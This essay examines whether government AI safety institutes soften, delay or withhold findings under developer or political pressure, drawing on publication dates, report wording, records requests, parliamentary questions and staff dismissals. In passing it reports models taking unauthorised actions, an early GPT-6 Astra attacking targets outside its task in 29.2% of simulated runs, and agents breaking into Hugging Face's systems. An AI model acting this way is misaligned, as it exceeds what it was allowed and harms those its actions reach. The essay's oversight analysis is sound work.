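Delay is easier to measure than withholding, because a delayed report has a publication date. The simplest measure is the number of days between a model's release and the publication of the institute's findings.

| Model | Tested by | Days from release or announcement to public findings |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | UK institute | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | Both | About 11 at most |
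| GPT-6 Astra | UK institute | 25 |
| GLM-5.2 | US centre | 31 |
| Mythos 5 | UK institute | More than 30 |

Two of these figures are inferences. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) probably appeared before 27 July, because it refers to an open-weight release due by that date as still to come. Mythos 5 was already out when the US government restricted its export in June, and the UK institute's findings on the model's unsanctioned behaviour came in August.

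The five UK cases are too few, and too different in subject, to show a pattern. The institute took six days to publish a result that made Mythos Preview sound uniquely powerful, and over a month to publish one that made its successor sound unruly. That difference looks suspicious, but the second result covered models from two companies, and establishing that a model did something nobody had authorised may take much longer than scoring it on a set of hacking tasks. The Astra findings were no more flattering than the second result, but were published faster, in 25 days.

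Counting from release also combines the time spent testing and writing with the time between finishing a report and publishing it. The centre finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release, and published it nine days later, on 17 July. A developer or a minister would have the chance to object during the second interval. In this case it was short, and the developer was a Chinese company with little influence in Washington. A reviewer would want the same two dates for a report on an American model.

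The distinction matters even more for models that an institute sees before release. The UK institute may have finished testing Mythos Preview weeks before the announcement. If so, six days is how long it waited to publish, not how long the testing took.

The best reason for an institute to delay publishing a finding is to give the company time to fix a fault before attackers learn of it. A reviewer can check this explanation against the date of the fix. OpenAI says, for example, that it fixed two faults in ChatGPT Agent within a day. If an institute kept quiet for three months about a fault fixed that quickly, it would need another reason for the delay.

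### Comparing the wording line by line

A text can mislead readers without containing a false statement. Turner and colleagues describe two trials of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine, both of which the FDA considered failures. The company's results appeared in a single journal article.

| In the FDA's files | In the journal article |
|---|---|
| Two separate trials, each with its own result | One analysis that pooled them |
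| The planned method of dealing with patients who dropped out | A different method, which made the pooled result statistically significant |
| No significant benefit in either trial | The significant pooled result in the abstract, with the separate failures starting on the fifth page of results |

When Turner and colleagues pooled the FDA's figures for the two trials, they found a small effect that could easily have been zero. A reader of the article alone could have worked out that the separate trials had failed, but only by reading far into it. To see that the choice of method had changed the answer, the reader would also have needed the FDA's file.

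The same comparison is possible for an AI model if the institute publishes its own text and the developer summarises it in a system card. The US centre's findings on GLM-5.2 can serve as the original. The summary beside them here is invented, and neither Z.ai nor any other company wrote it. Imagine that a developer had received these findings privately and put one sentence in its system card: "Independent government testing found this to be the most capable model of its kind, with stronger resistance to jailbreaking." (Jailbreaking means getting a model to ignore its safeguards.)

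| What the centre found | In the invented summary | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release | The most capable model of its kind | Stronger: "probably" has gone |
| Its safeguards allow help with developing cyberattacks | Nothing | Omitted |
| It blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than American reference models | Nothing | Omitted |
| It appears potentially more robust against hijacking and jailbreaking than the other Chinese open-weight models tested | Stronger resistance to jailbreaking | Stronger: the doubt and the comparison group have gone |
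| People who run the model themselves can get round its safeguards | Nothing | Omitted |

The summary is thoroughly misleading because it strengthens the two favourable findings and drops the three unfavourable ones. It still covers 40% of the findings, nearly three times the rate at which the drug companies' press releases matched the FDA's letters. So a reviewer should record the direction of each change as well as counting matches, and should give most weight to the most important findings, as Lurie and colleagues did with death rates. Two people should score the texts separately, since it isn't always obvious whether a change of wording changes the meaning.

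CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is online in full, so the public can check NIST's summary against the findings. The 21-page report opens with the same main conclusions as the web page NIST posted nine days later, so there is no sign of softening between the two. The public can't make the same check for the joint safeguard tests of September 2025, because both institutes left it to OpenAI and Anthropic to give the details.

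A comparison with a system card mainly tests the developer. A reviewer could test the institute by comparing its reports on similar faults at two companies. Suppose the institute wrote that one company's safeguard "failed" after six hours of attack and that another's "could be further strengthened" after five. If nothing in the results explained the difference in wording, that difference would be a conduct indicator. The reviewer could find it without private documents, provided the institute published how long each attack took.

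### What the UK institute published in 2026

The UK institute has published findings that developers would probably have preferred to keep private. Its August 2026 report described unauthorised actions by models from OpenAI and Anthropic and named the models, including Mythos 5. On 28 September it published results on GPT-6 Astra, The Next Web reported. In 29.2% of runs of a simulation, an early version of Astra carried out an unprompted attack on targets outside the limits of its task, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

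The institute tested Astra with OpenAI's filters for dangerous cyber requests switched off, so the figure doesn't show how often the released product would do this, as OpenAI could reasonably point out. But the institute reported a specific result, named the company's most powerful model, and showed that the problem was more than four times as common as before. It did so a few weeks after Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1, when the institute's staff had good reason to worry about losing access.

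This is the best public evidence against capture at either institute. Suppose a reviewer thinks 80% of independent institutes, and 40% of captured ones, would have published something like the August report with the models' names in it. The probability of capture would then fall from 20% to about 11%. The September results should lower it further, but by less than they would on their own, because the August report and the September results may both follow from one decision to publish this kind of finding.

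The August and September findings don't rule out selective withholding. In Turner's first study, journals accurately reported three of the 36 negative or questionable trials, so even a badly biased record included some unfavorable results. To judge whether the August and September findings are typical, a reviewer would need to know what else the institute found in those months. CEPA's total of more than 30 counts models rather than listing tests, and one model might have gone through several tests.

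In *Reflections on AISI*, Geoffrey Irving, the institute's departing chief scientist, writes that other governments took up its results on Mythos and that a lot happens behind the scenes "(and I assure you it is happening)". He is well placed to know, but outsiders can't verify what he says.

The line-by-line comparison could actually be done with the Astra results. A reviewer could check whether OpenAI's system card reports the 29.2% rate, the increase from the earlier model, and that nobody had asked for the attack. In fairness to OpenAI, the card should also mention the disabled filters and the simulation. If it described the test conditions but not the result, readers could find the missing result in the institute's own publication.

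### The red-teaming report that NIST never published

The clearest known case of an unpublished report involves NIST, the US centre's parent agency. In autumn 2024, NIST invited outsiders to red-team AI systems, and their findings went into a report that NIST never published. The magazine WIRED revealed this in August 2025.

One participant confirmed the story on a Williams College website. According to *unofficial publication* (2025), the report documented the weaknesses and how the participants had exploited them. The participant noted that it was January 2025, the month President Trump took office, and invited readers to "draw your own conclusions".

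The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* relays a WIRED report in which several people familiar with the matter said that NIST had held back the study's findings to avoid a conflict with the incoming administration. A former NIST staff member said that releasing such studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden, and compared the situation to the suppression of research on climate change and tobacco. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

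There is good evidence that the report exists and that NIST didn't publish it, because a participant says so independently of WIRED. The evidence about the reason is weaker, because it comes from unnamed people who spoke to a single magazine, and The Decoder's article only repeats their account. The participant's remark about the date is an inference anyone could make.

Politics is still the most plausible cause. The sources gave that reason, the timing fits, and neither the participant nor The Decoder reports that a developer asked NIST to withhold anything. The administration's AI plan of July 2025 seems to be evidence against this, since it called for the same kind of red-teaming the report described. But the plan also ordered NIST to remove terms such as "misinformation" and "climate change" from its guidance on AI risks, so officials may have expected objections to the report's language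 more than its subject. They may also have misjudged what the new government would object to.

If studies like this were also hard to release under Biden, as the former staff member's remark suggests, fear of Trump can't be the whole explanation. Other possible reasons are a cautious approval process, worry about helping attackers, and a wish to avoid upsetting companies, though nobody has produced evidence for the last of these. The case is weak evidence of developer capture, but much stronger evidence that NIST can finish a study of AI weaknesses and leave it unpublished, and that officials may do so before anyone orders them to.

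The story came out because NIST had invited outsiders to take part, and they knew that a report existed, much as Turner knew from the FDA's list which trials had been run. When an institute's own staff carry out a test under a confidentiality agreement, nobody outside the institute and the developer would know to ask about a missing report. An institute could make findings harder to withhold by including a few outside scientists in its tests and leaving them free to confirm that a test took place, even if they couldn't discuss the methods.

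### When secrecy is about security

Institutes are right to keep methods of attack secret. It is harder to decide whether they should publish a result without the method. If an institute announced that a particular model's safeguards fail after eight hours of attack, it would give no instructions, but an attacker who had given up after five hours might try again.

The two institutes' evaluation of Kimi K3 shows that they can describe a danger without explaining how to cause it. They had models attempt a simulated attack, divided into steps, on a company's network. According to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended businesses on its own if someone directed it and gave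 it a way into the network. Those businesses can act on this conclusion, and an attacker learns little from it about how to carry out an attack.

When an institute cites security as its reason for publishing nothing about a test, a reviewer can ask why it couldn't publish a result that gives nothing away, like the warning about Kimi K3. The institute may have a good reason. People needed a warning about Kimi K3 because its developer was about to release it to everyone. But if only a few approved partners can use a model, a public score might mainly help foreign spies decide which company to break into.

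Companies also object on grounds of commercial confidentiality, as the drug industry did over the FDA's rejection letters. *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency When Drugs are Rejected* (Gaffney, 2015) reports that an FDA task force proposed in 2010 to publish the letters. The industry replied that they contained confidential information about unapproved drugs and that releasing them without each company's permission would be illegal. The agency didn't adopt the proposal at the time.

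In September 2025 the FDA changed course and announced that it would publish new letters promptly, removing trade secrets but leaving in the companies' names. Those redactions were enough to address an objection that had seemed to rule out publication. The FDA also released 89 older letters about pending or withdrawn applications. *Radical Transparency, Act II* (Wicks and Butler, 2025) says the public had never before had access to letters about unapproved products.

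AI institutes can't simply copy this. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States has to deal with the FDA whether or not it likes what the agency publishes, whereas a developer can stop lending its models to an institute. An editor can also remove a trade secret from a letter fairly easily, but in a report on a broken safeguard, the informative sentence may also be the dangerous one. The case still suggests that institutes should respond to a claim of confidentiality by editing a report rather than withholding it.

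An institute can't cite security as a reason to withhold findings that wouldn't help an attacker, such as a chatbot's bad medical advice or a developer's overstated test scores. This check is now less useful because both institutes concentrate on security risks and so have fewer such findings to publish.

### Named and unnamed models

An institute can also publish a finding without saying whose model it concerns. In TechInformed's account of the Kimi K3 test, the Chinese models are named, but the American ones are described only as "the leading U.S. models" and as four closed models that completed the whole attack. The two best of these four succeeded in six and seven out of ten attempts. Readers learn that some American models are much better at hacking than Kimi K3, but not which ones.

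The report on GLM-5.2 is less consistent. NIST names OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 when it compares capabilities, but its main finding on biology questions, which compares safety, refers only to "reference U.S. models". Leaving out the names could hide a large difference between the American companies, though not a loss to GLM-5.2, which did worse than the American models on that test. If one American model blocked 95% of the questions and another blocked 60%, a customer would want to know which one blocked more.

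An institute can have innocent reasons for not naming the models it tested. Naming the model that is best at hacking tells criminals which one to try, and some developers may have lent the institute versions that differ from the ones they sell. An institute might also get access to more models by promising anonymity, and a general finding about six models can be more useful to governments than a detailed one about a single model.

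Leaving a model unnamed is most worrying when the decision depends on who would be embarrassed. To detect this, a reviewer could list every finding in an institute's reports, mark it as favourable or unfavourable to the developer, and note whether the report names the model. If an institute named American models in 90% of the favourable findings and 30% of the unfavourable ones, security would be a poor explanation for the difference, unless the unfavourable findings were also more useful to attackers. The reviewer could check for that by comparing only findings on the same subject, such as how well each company's safeguards resisted attack.

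The UK institute's statement that it found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested is a mild form of the same problem. The statement is a serious criticism of the industry, but no company loses customers over it, because it gives buyers no reason to prefer one developer to another. The August and September reports put more pressure on particular companies because they named the models.

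## What records requests, parliaments and insiders can add

In Britain and the United States, anyone who suspects that an institute has withheld or softened a finding can use freedom-of-information laws to request the records behind it. Legislators and auditors can often see more than the public can, and staff sometimes talk. These sources can provide evidence that the institute did not choose to publish, although that evidence still depends on what people decide to request, what they decide to release and whether they decide to speak.

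### What anyone can request

The records most relevant to developer capture are an institute's agreements with developers, developers' comments on its draft reports, logs of meetings between the two, and lists of gifts and hospitality. The British government already publishes records of ministers' meetings and hospitality, so a request there is most useful when it covers the institute's own staff.

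*Combined FOIA Requests* (2026), a set of letters from the American campaign group Protect Democracy to four federal agencies, shows how broad a request can be. The group asked for emails, text messages, voicemail transcripts and meeting notes, and for records of how officials had searched for them. American agencies have 20 working days to respond and must release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. If they withhold records and the requester sues, they normally have to produce a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and gives the reason for withholding it.

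British bodies also have 20 working days to answer a request. British law gives a right to information rather than to particular documents, so a reviewer can ask for a number, such as how many draft reports developers commented on last year. A request for a number is harder to refuse than a request for the drafts because a number contains no trade secrets or methods of attack.

Officials in both countries can refuse on similar grounds.

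| Reason for refusing | UK section | US exemption |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 24 | 1 |
| Another law forbids release | 44 | 3 |
| Commercial interests or confidence | 41, 43 | 4 |
| Internal deliberation | 35, 36 | 5 |
| Personal information | 40 | 6 |

In Britain, officials who want to withhold information on grounds of national security, policy-making or commercial interests must weigh the public interest in releasing it. Section 41, which covers information given to them in confidence, doesn't require this, although the law of confidence has its own public-interest defence. A developer can strengthen a section 41 claim by marking everything it sends as confidential.

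A developer's comments on an American draft report should be easier to get than the officials' own discussion of it. Exemption 5 covers memos within and between agencies, and comments from a company defending its own product are neither. The US centre could still cite Exemption 4 if the comments contained commercial secrets. The company could also file a reverse-FOIA suit to stop the release. The Department of Justice's *Heritage Found. v. DOJ* (2026) summarises a ruling that former President Biden could bring such a suit over records protected by privacy law, though the court thought he was unlikely to win.

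### Requests about the UK institute

In September 2024 someone filed a records request about an invitation-only conference that the institute was planning in San Francisco. DSIT, the department then responsible for the institute, answered within a week. According to its reply, *Frontier AI Safety Framework Conference* (2024), the main audience was staff from companies that had signed safety commitments, with outside researchers as a secondary audience. Company employees could not get public money for travel. DSIT withheld the invitees' names as personal data and didn't address the requester's question about which organisations they would represent. Company names aren't personal data, so a reviewer should ask for them in a separate question.

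Another request that month concerned the outside interests of Matt Clifford, who had helped to set up the institute, and of the investor Saul Klein. The reply took 28 days. DSIT's *Declarations of interest for Matt Clifford and Saul Klein* (2024) states that the department had published Clifford's declaration that same day, citing the wider public interest. The department also released his appointment letter. The request therefore made the declaration public, but the department withheld the value of Clifford's shareholdings, so readers could not tell whether his stakes were large or trivial.

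Neither request covered the institute's agreements with developers or its test results. Rulings by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which handles complaints about refused requests, suggest that these records would be much harder to get. In the ICO's *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026), the Commissioner let the Home Office withhold an evaluation of AI tools for processing asylum claims because it related to policy-making and contained information given in confidence. An institute could make the same arguments for withholding a report on an unreleased model.

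Similar obstacles limit access to meeting records. When asked for papers from ministers' meetings with Amazon about an £8 billion investment, DSIT released only some of them. In the ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)* (2025), the Commissioner accepted that releasing the rest could harm commercial interests and the conduct of public affairs.

Complaining to the ICO can still get more information released. The ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025) concerns information about the 2024 general election that the department had withheld on national security grounds. The department released more of it while the Commissioner was investigating, and the Commissioner upheld the decision to withhold the rest.

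Appeals over refused records requests are slow. In December 2023, a man asked HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, about its use of generative AI. HMRC first confirmed that it held the information, then refused to confirm or deny it, and the Information Commissioner ruled against him 11 months after his request. He won in 2025, but the First-tier Tribunal's *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025) gave HMRC another 35 working days to say whether it held the information and either supply it or give new grounds for refusing. According to SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools*, the tribunal found no evidence that a simple confirmation would increase the risk of fraud. A reviewer could use the same argument against an institute that refused to say whether it had tested a model already on sale.

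The wording of a request can also affect whether it succeeds. DSIT refused a request for emails and chat messages containing a link to a particular news article, saying it was too burdensome, even though it covered only messages sent on a single day. In another case, DSIT said that separating a minister's official ChatGPT conversations from the rest of a data file would exceed the legal cost limit, but extracting a plain-text copy would not.

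Narrow factual questions work better. The consultancy Valliance asked what trials the technology department had run under the government's memorandum with OpenAI. UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026) reports that the answer, more than seven months after the signing, was none. Another good target is the review of the institute's risk assessment methods for which DSIT (2025) issued a contract notice. If the review was completed, an outside account of the institute's weaknesses already exists.

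### A complete refusal in Washington

On 7 August 2026, Protect Democracy asked four agencies for records on the voluntary framework under which the government reviews unreleased models. It requested the framework's text, the names of the companies taking part and the legal basis. The group's lawyer swore on 1 September that none of the agencies had produced any records (El-Mallawany, 2026, *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany*). Two had not acknowledged the request, and a third had told her that it couldn't accept requests as attachments and asked her to paste the text into an email.

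The group sued that day and narrowed its request two weeks later. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* says the two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government refused the entire request on 30 October. The process took 12 weeks, which is quick by American standards. El-Mallawany says ordinary requests routinely take "many months or longer".

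Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), an article on a little-known site, describes the government's index, which lists 30 records totalling 60 pages. Two are the seven-page framework and a seven-page draft of an executive order. The other 28 are messages to AI developers naming "trusted partners", the organisations allowed to use a model before its release. The government withheld these messages under Exemptions 1, 3 and 4, arguing that it had drawn the names from companies' confidential customer lists. As one would expect for messages to outsiders, it did not cite Exemption 5 for them.

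The public still learned from this refusal that officials were writing to developers between 25 June and 17 September about who could use unreleased models, and how many such messages the search found. The messages suggest that the government had a say in companies' choice of customers, which is closer to political control than to developer capture. They don't show how anyone tested the models.

The national security claim is open to challenge. Exemption 1 applies only to classified information, and El-Mallawany cites reports that the White House acknowledged in August that the framework was not classified. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* quotes a spokesperson as saying of unclassified material, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Officials may have classified the framework later, but they would have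 to persuade a judge that they had good reason. The Department of Justice's *Project Priv. Surveillance Accountability Inc. v. ODNI* (2025) quotes a court that rejected an intelligence agency's use of "identical boilerplate language" to justify such secrecy. As of early November, no court had ruled on the framework.

Protect Democracy did not write to NIST or the US centre, so the case doesn't show how they would respond. They would probably cite several of the same exemptions, and a refusal would be very weak evidence of capture. Suppose 95% of captured institutes and 90% of independent ones would refuse to release their agreements with developers. A refusal would then raise a 20% probability of capture to only about 21%.

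Even successful records requests give a biased picture. People ask about things they have already heard of. For example, they could ask about NIST's unpublished red-teaming report once WIRED had written about it. Officials release harmless documents most readily, and a phone call in which an executive asked for a softer conclusion may leave no record. A reviewer who reads 50 released emails and finds nothing improper has learned little about the emails officials withheld.

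### What Parliament has obtained

A written question from an MP is among the fastest ways to get a government response. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the UK institute their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. The government replied in 12 days, but said it does not give a "running commentary" on models being tested, according to Parallel Parliament. Yet ministers named Mythos and Fable to the House of Lords in June, and Gemini 4 Argon to the press in October. They seem to name models when the news is good, so a count based on their statements would probably overstate the institute's access.

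Committees can ask follow-up questions. The Commons business committee received a letter from Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, explaining why Mythos 5.1 was missing from the institute's tests. According to ITPro, the letter mentioned "long-standing arrangements to test models from major AI developers", which the committee could now ask to see. The science committee got less information in 2024, when it had to ask the next government to name the developers that had refused access.

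These committees have the formal power to send for people, papers and records, but forcing a minister to hand over a document takes a vote of the whole House of Commons, where the government usually has a majority. Civil servants give evidence on behalf of their ministers, so de Zoete would not be free to criticise government policy at a hearing.

Unlike an internal email, De Zoete's letter to the committee was meant for MPs and journalists to read, and staff wrote or checked every sentence with that in mind. The letter is good evidence of what the institute was prepared to defend in public, and of facts that would be embarrassing to get wrong, but it is unlikely to reveal a disagreement among staff. Committees also tend to investigate what is already in the news, and the letter mostly concerned an exclusion that the Financial Times had already reported.

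### What auditors could examine

Public auditors can see files that committees and the public can't. Britain's National Audit Office has a legal right to the documents it needs from government departments, and examines whether they spend money economically, efficiently and effectively. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) does similar work for Congress. Both can report what they find in a secret document without publishing it.

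An auditor could use the UK institute's full list of tests to find those that didn't lead to a published report, and read the files on them. It could also compare drafts with final versions, or check evaluators' declared interests against the models they tested. These checks fit an auditor's usual job of examining whether a body follows its own rules and produces reliable work. But the National Audit Office is not allowed to question the merits of a policy, so it couldn't say that ministers were wrong to make testing voluntary.

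An audit can easily take a year, and it may never happen. Auditors choose among thousands of programmes, and an institute that costs £66 million a year is small. Most of the GAO's work comes from congressional requests or legal requirements, so the majority party strongly influences what it examines. An auditor would also need staff or advisers who could tell whether rewriting a paragraph about a model's safeguards had changed its meaning.

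The GAO sends its draft to the agency concerned, then prints the agency's written comments in the final report with its own response. Readers can see what the agency objected to and whether the auditors gave way. AI institutes could do the same with developers' comments, leaving out dangerous details, and then nobody would need a records request to find them.

### Staff who talk and staff who can't

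Insiders can describe what happened in a meeting, which written records may leave out. But the UK institute's staff work under "strict non-disclosure agreements", according to a Bloomberg columnist in Mint. She reports that they privately discuss their fears about new AI systems and that many want more government intervention. Those concerns are about the technology rather than about the institute protecting developers.

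Confidentiality agreements are weak evidence of capture, because people who handle unreleased models and methods of attack would have to keep secrets at any institute. Who can enforce the agreements would matter more. Ministers can allow staff to speak if they owe confidentiality only to the government, but if staff have also signed agreements with a developer, the company might be able to threaten an evaluator who wanted to describe an embarrassing fault. A reviewer could request a blank copy of the agreement, which would contain no personal data and probably no secrets.

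British employers can't use a contract to prevent whistleblowing that the law protects. Workers can rely on that protection most easily when they report to their employer or an official body, and much less easily when they go to a newspaper. It also doesn't cover a disclosure that is itself a crime, such as a breach of the Official Secrets Act. An evaluator with a real complaint might therefore take it to an official who never makes it public.

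Former staff have more freedom, but they mostly write about policy. El-Mallawany cites an August 2026 essay by Jake Taylor, whom she calls the founding director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though Elizabeth Kelly had led the body under its earlier name. Taylor argued that the government should create public, standardised testing tools, and that the benefit of trusted, independent standards outweighs any risk from disclosure. His essay shows that someone who ran the centre thinks more openness is possible. Like Geoffrey Irving's posts about the UK institute, it doesn't identify a withheld finding.

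Insiders who speak out are not typical of their colleagues. People with a grievance have more reason to talk than contented staff, people who can afford to lose their jobs risk less, and people who hope to work for a developer have a reason to stay quiet. Insiders may also know only part of what happened. An evaluator may see that a paragraph was cut, for example, but not know who asked for the cut. An insider may talk to a journalist within days, or nobody may speak for ten years, so silence is hard to interpret.

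### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni, who are listed first on the 2025 paper about monitoring models' reasoning, had both moved from testing developers' models to working for a developer. Korbak had come from the UK institute. Anyone counting departures from the institute would record his move as a possible sign of capture, but he later criticised OpenAI in public.

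The Wall Street Journal first reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers. Its unnamed sources, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, said the company had accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. The researchers gave their own accounts on 8 October. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the nonprofit that investigated how the company's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that he was told he had lost his job "because of the way I communicated with METR", with no details and nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job, and that he believed the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

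According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Wang warned that employees who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be next.

OpenAI disputes all this. In the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company says that an investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It also told the Journal that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm, but it has not said publicly what else the three did.

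The two sides seem to agree that contact with an outside organisation was at least part of the case. They disagree about whether it broke the rules and whether it was the real reason for OpenAI's decision. Outsiders can't settle this, because they haven't seen the messages, the policy or the investigation. Both sides also have an interest in defending themselves, since the researchers' reputations and OpenAI's decision are in question. It would help to know whether OpenAI had kept other employees who shared similar information with a commercial partner.

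The case concerns a company's treatment of its own staff and involves METR, a private organization, so it is not evidence that either government institute is captured. But the institutes also depend on company engineers to explain how a safeguard works or mention where it is weak. If those engineers now fear for their jobs, an evaluator may get shorter answers and miss a fault without anyone ordering her to be lenient. This could happen even if OpenAI's account is entirely true, since other employees don't know exactly what the three did wrong. The UK institute could check by comparing how quickly and fully OpenAI's staff answered technical questions before and after October.

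### The documents that would settle most questions

A reviewer with one day inside an institute would not need to read everything. These records would answer most of the questions that outsiders can only guess at:

- **Draft reports with the developer's comments attached**, and the institute's reply to each comment. They would show what the company asked for and what changed, which is the link between influence and conduct that the public record almost never contains.
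- The original test logs for the same reports. If evaluators left out a finding because they expected the company to object, the first draft would already look clean, and only the logs would show that the finding existed.
- The signed access agreements, especially any clauses on reviewing reports, removing material and ending access.
- A complete list of tests, with the result, the decision on whether to publish, and the name of whoever made that decision.
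- Messages between the institute, ministers and the developer in the weeks around a disputed decision. For Mythos 5.1, they could date Anthropic's decision to exclude the institute.
- Records of who stepped aside from which tests, and when departing staff began talking to a developer about a job.

Ten draft reports with comments would be more useful than a thousand routine emails, provided the reviewer chose the ten from a complete list. If the institute chose them, it could leave out the drafts in which a developer got the changes it wanted.
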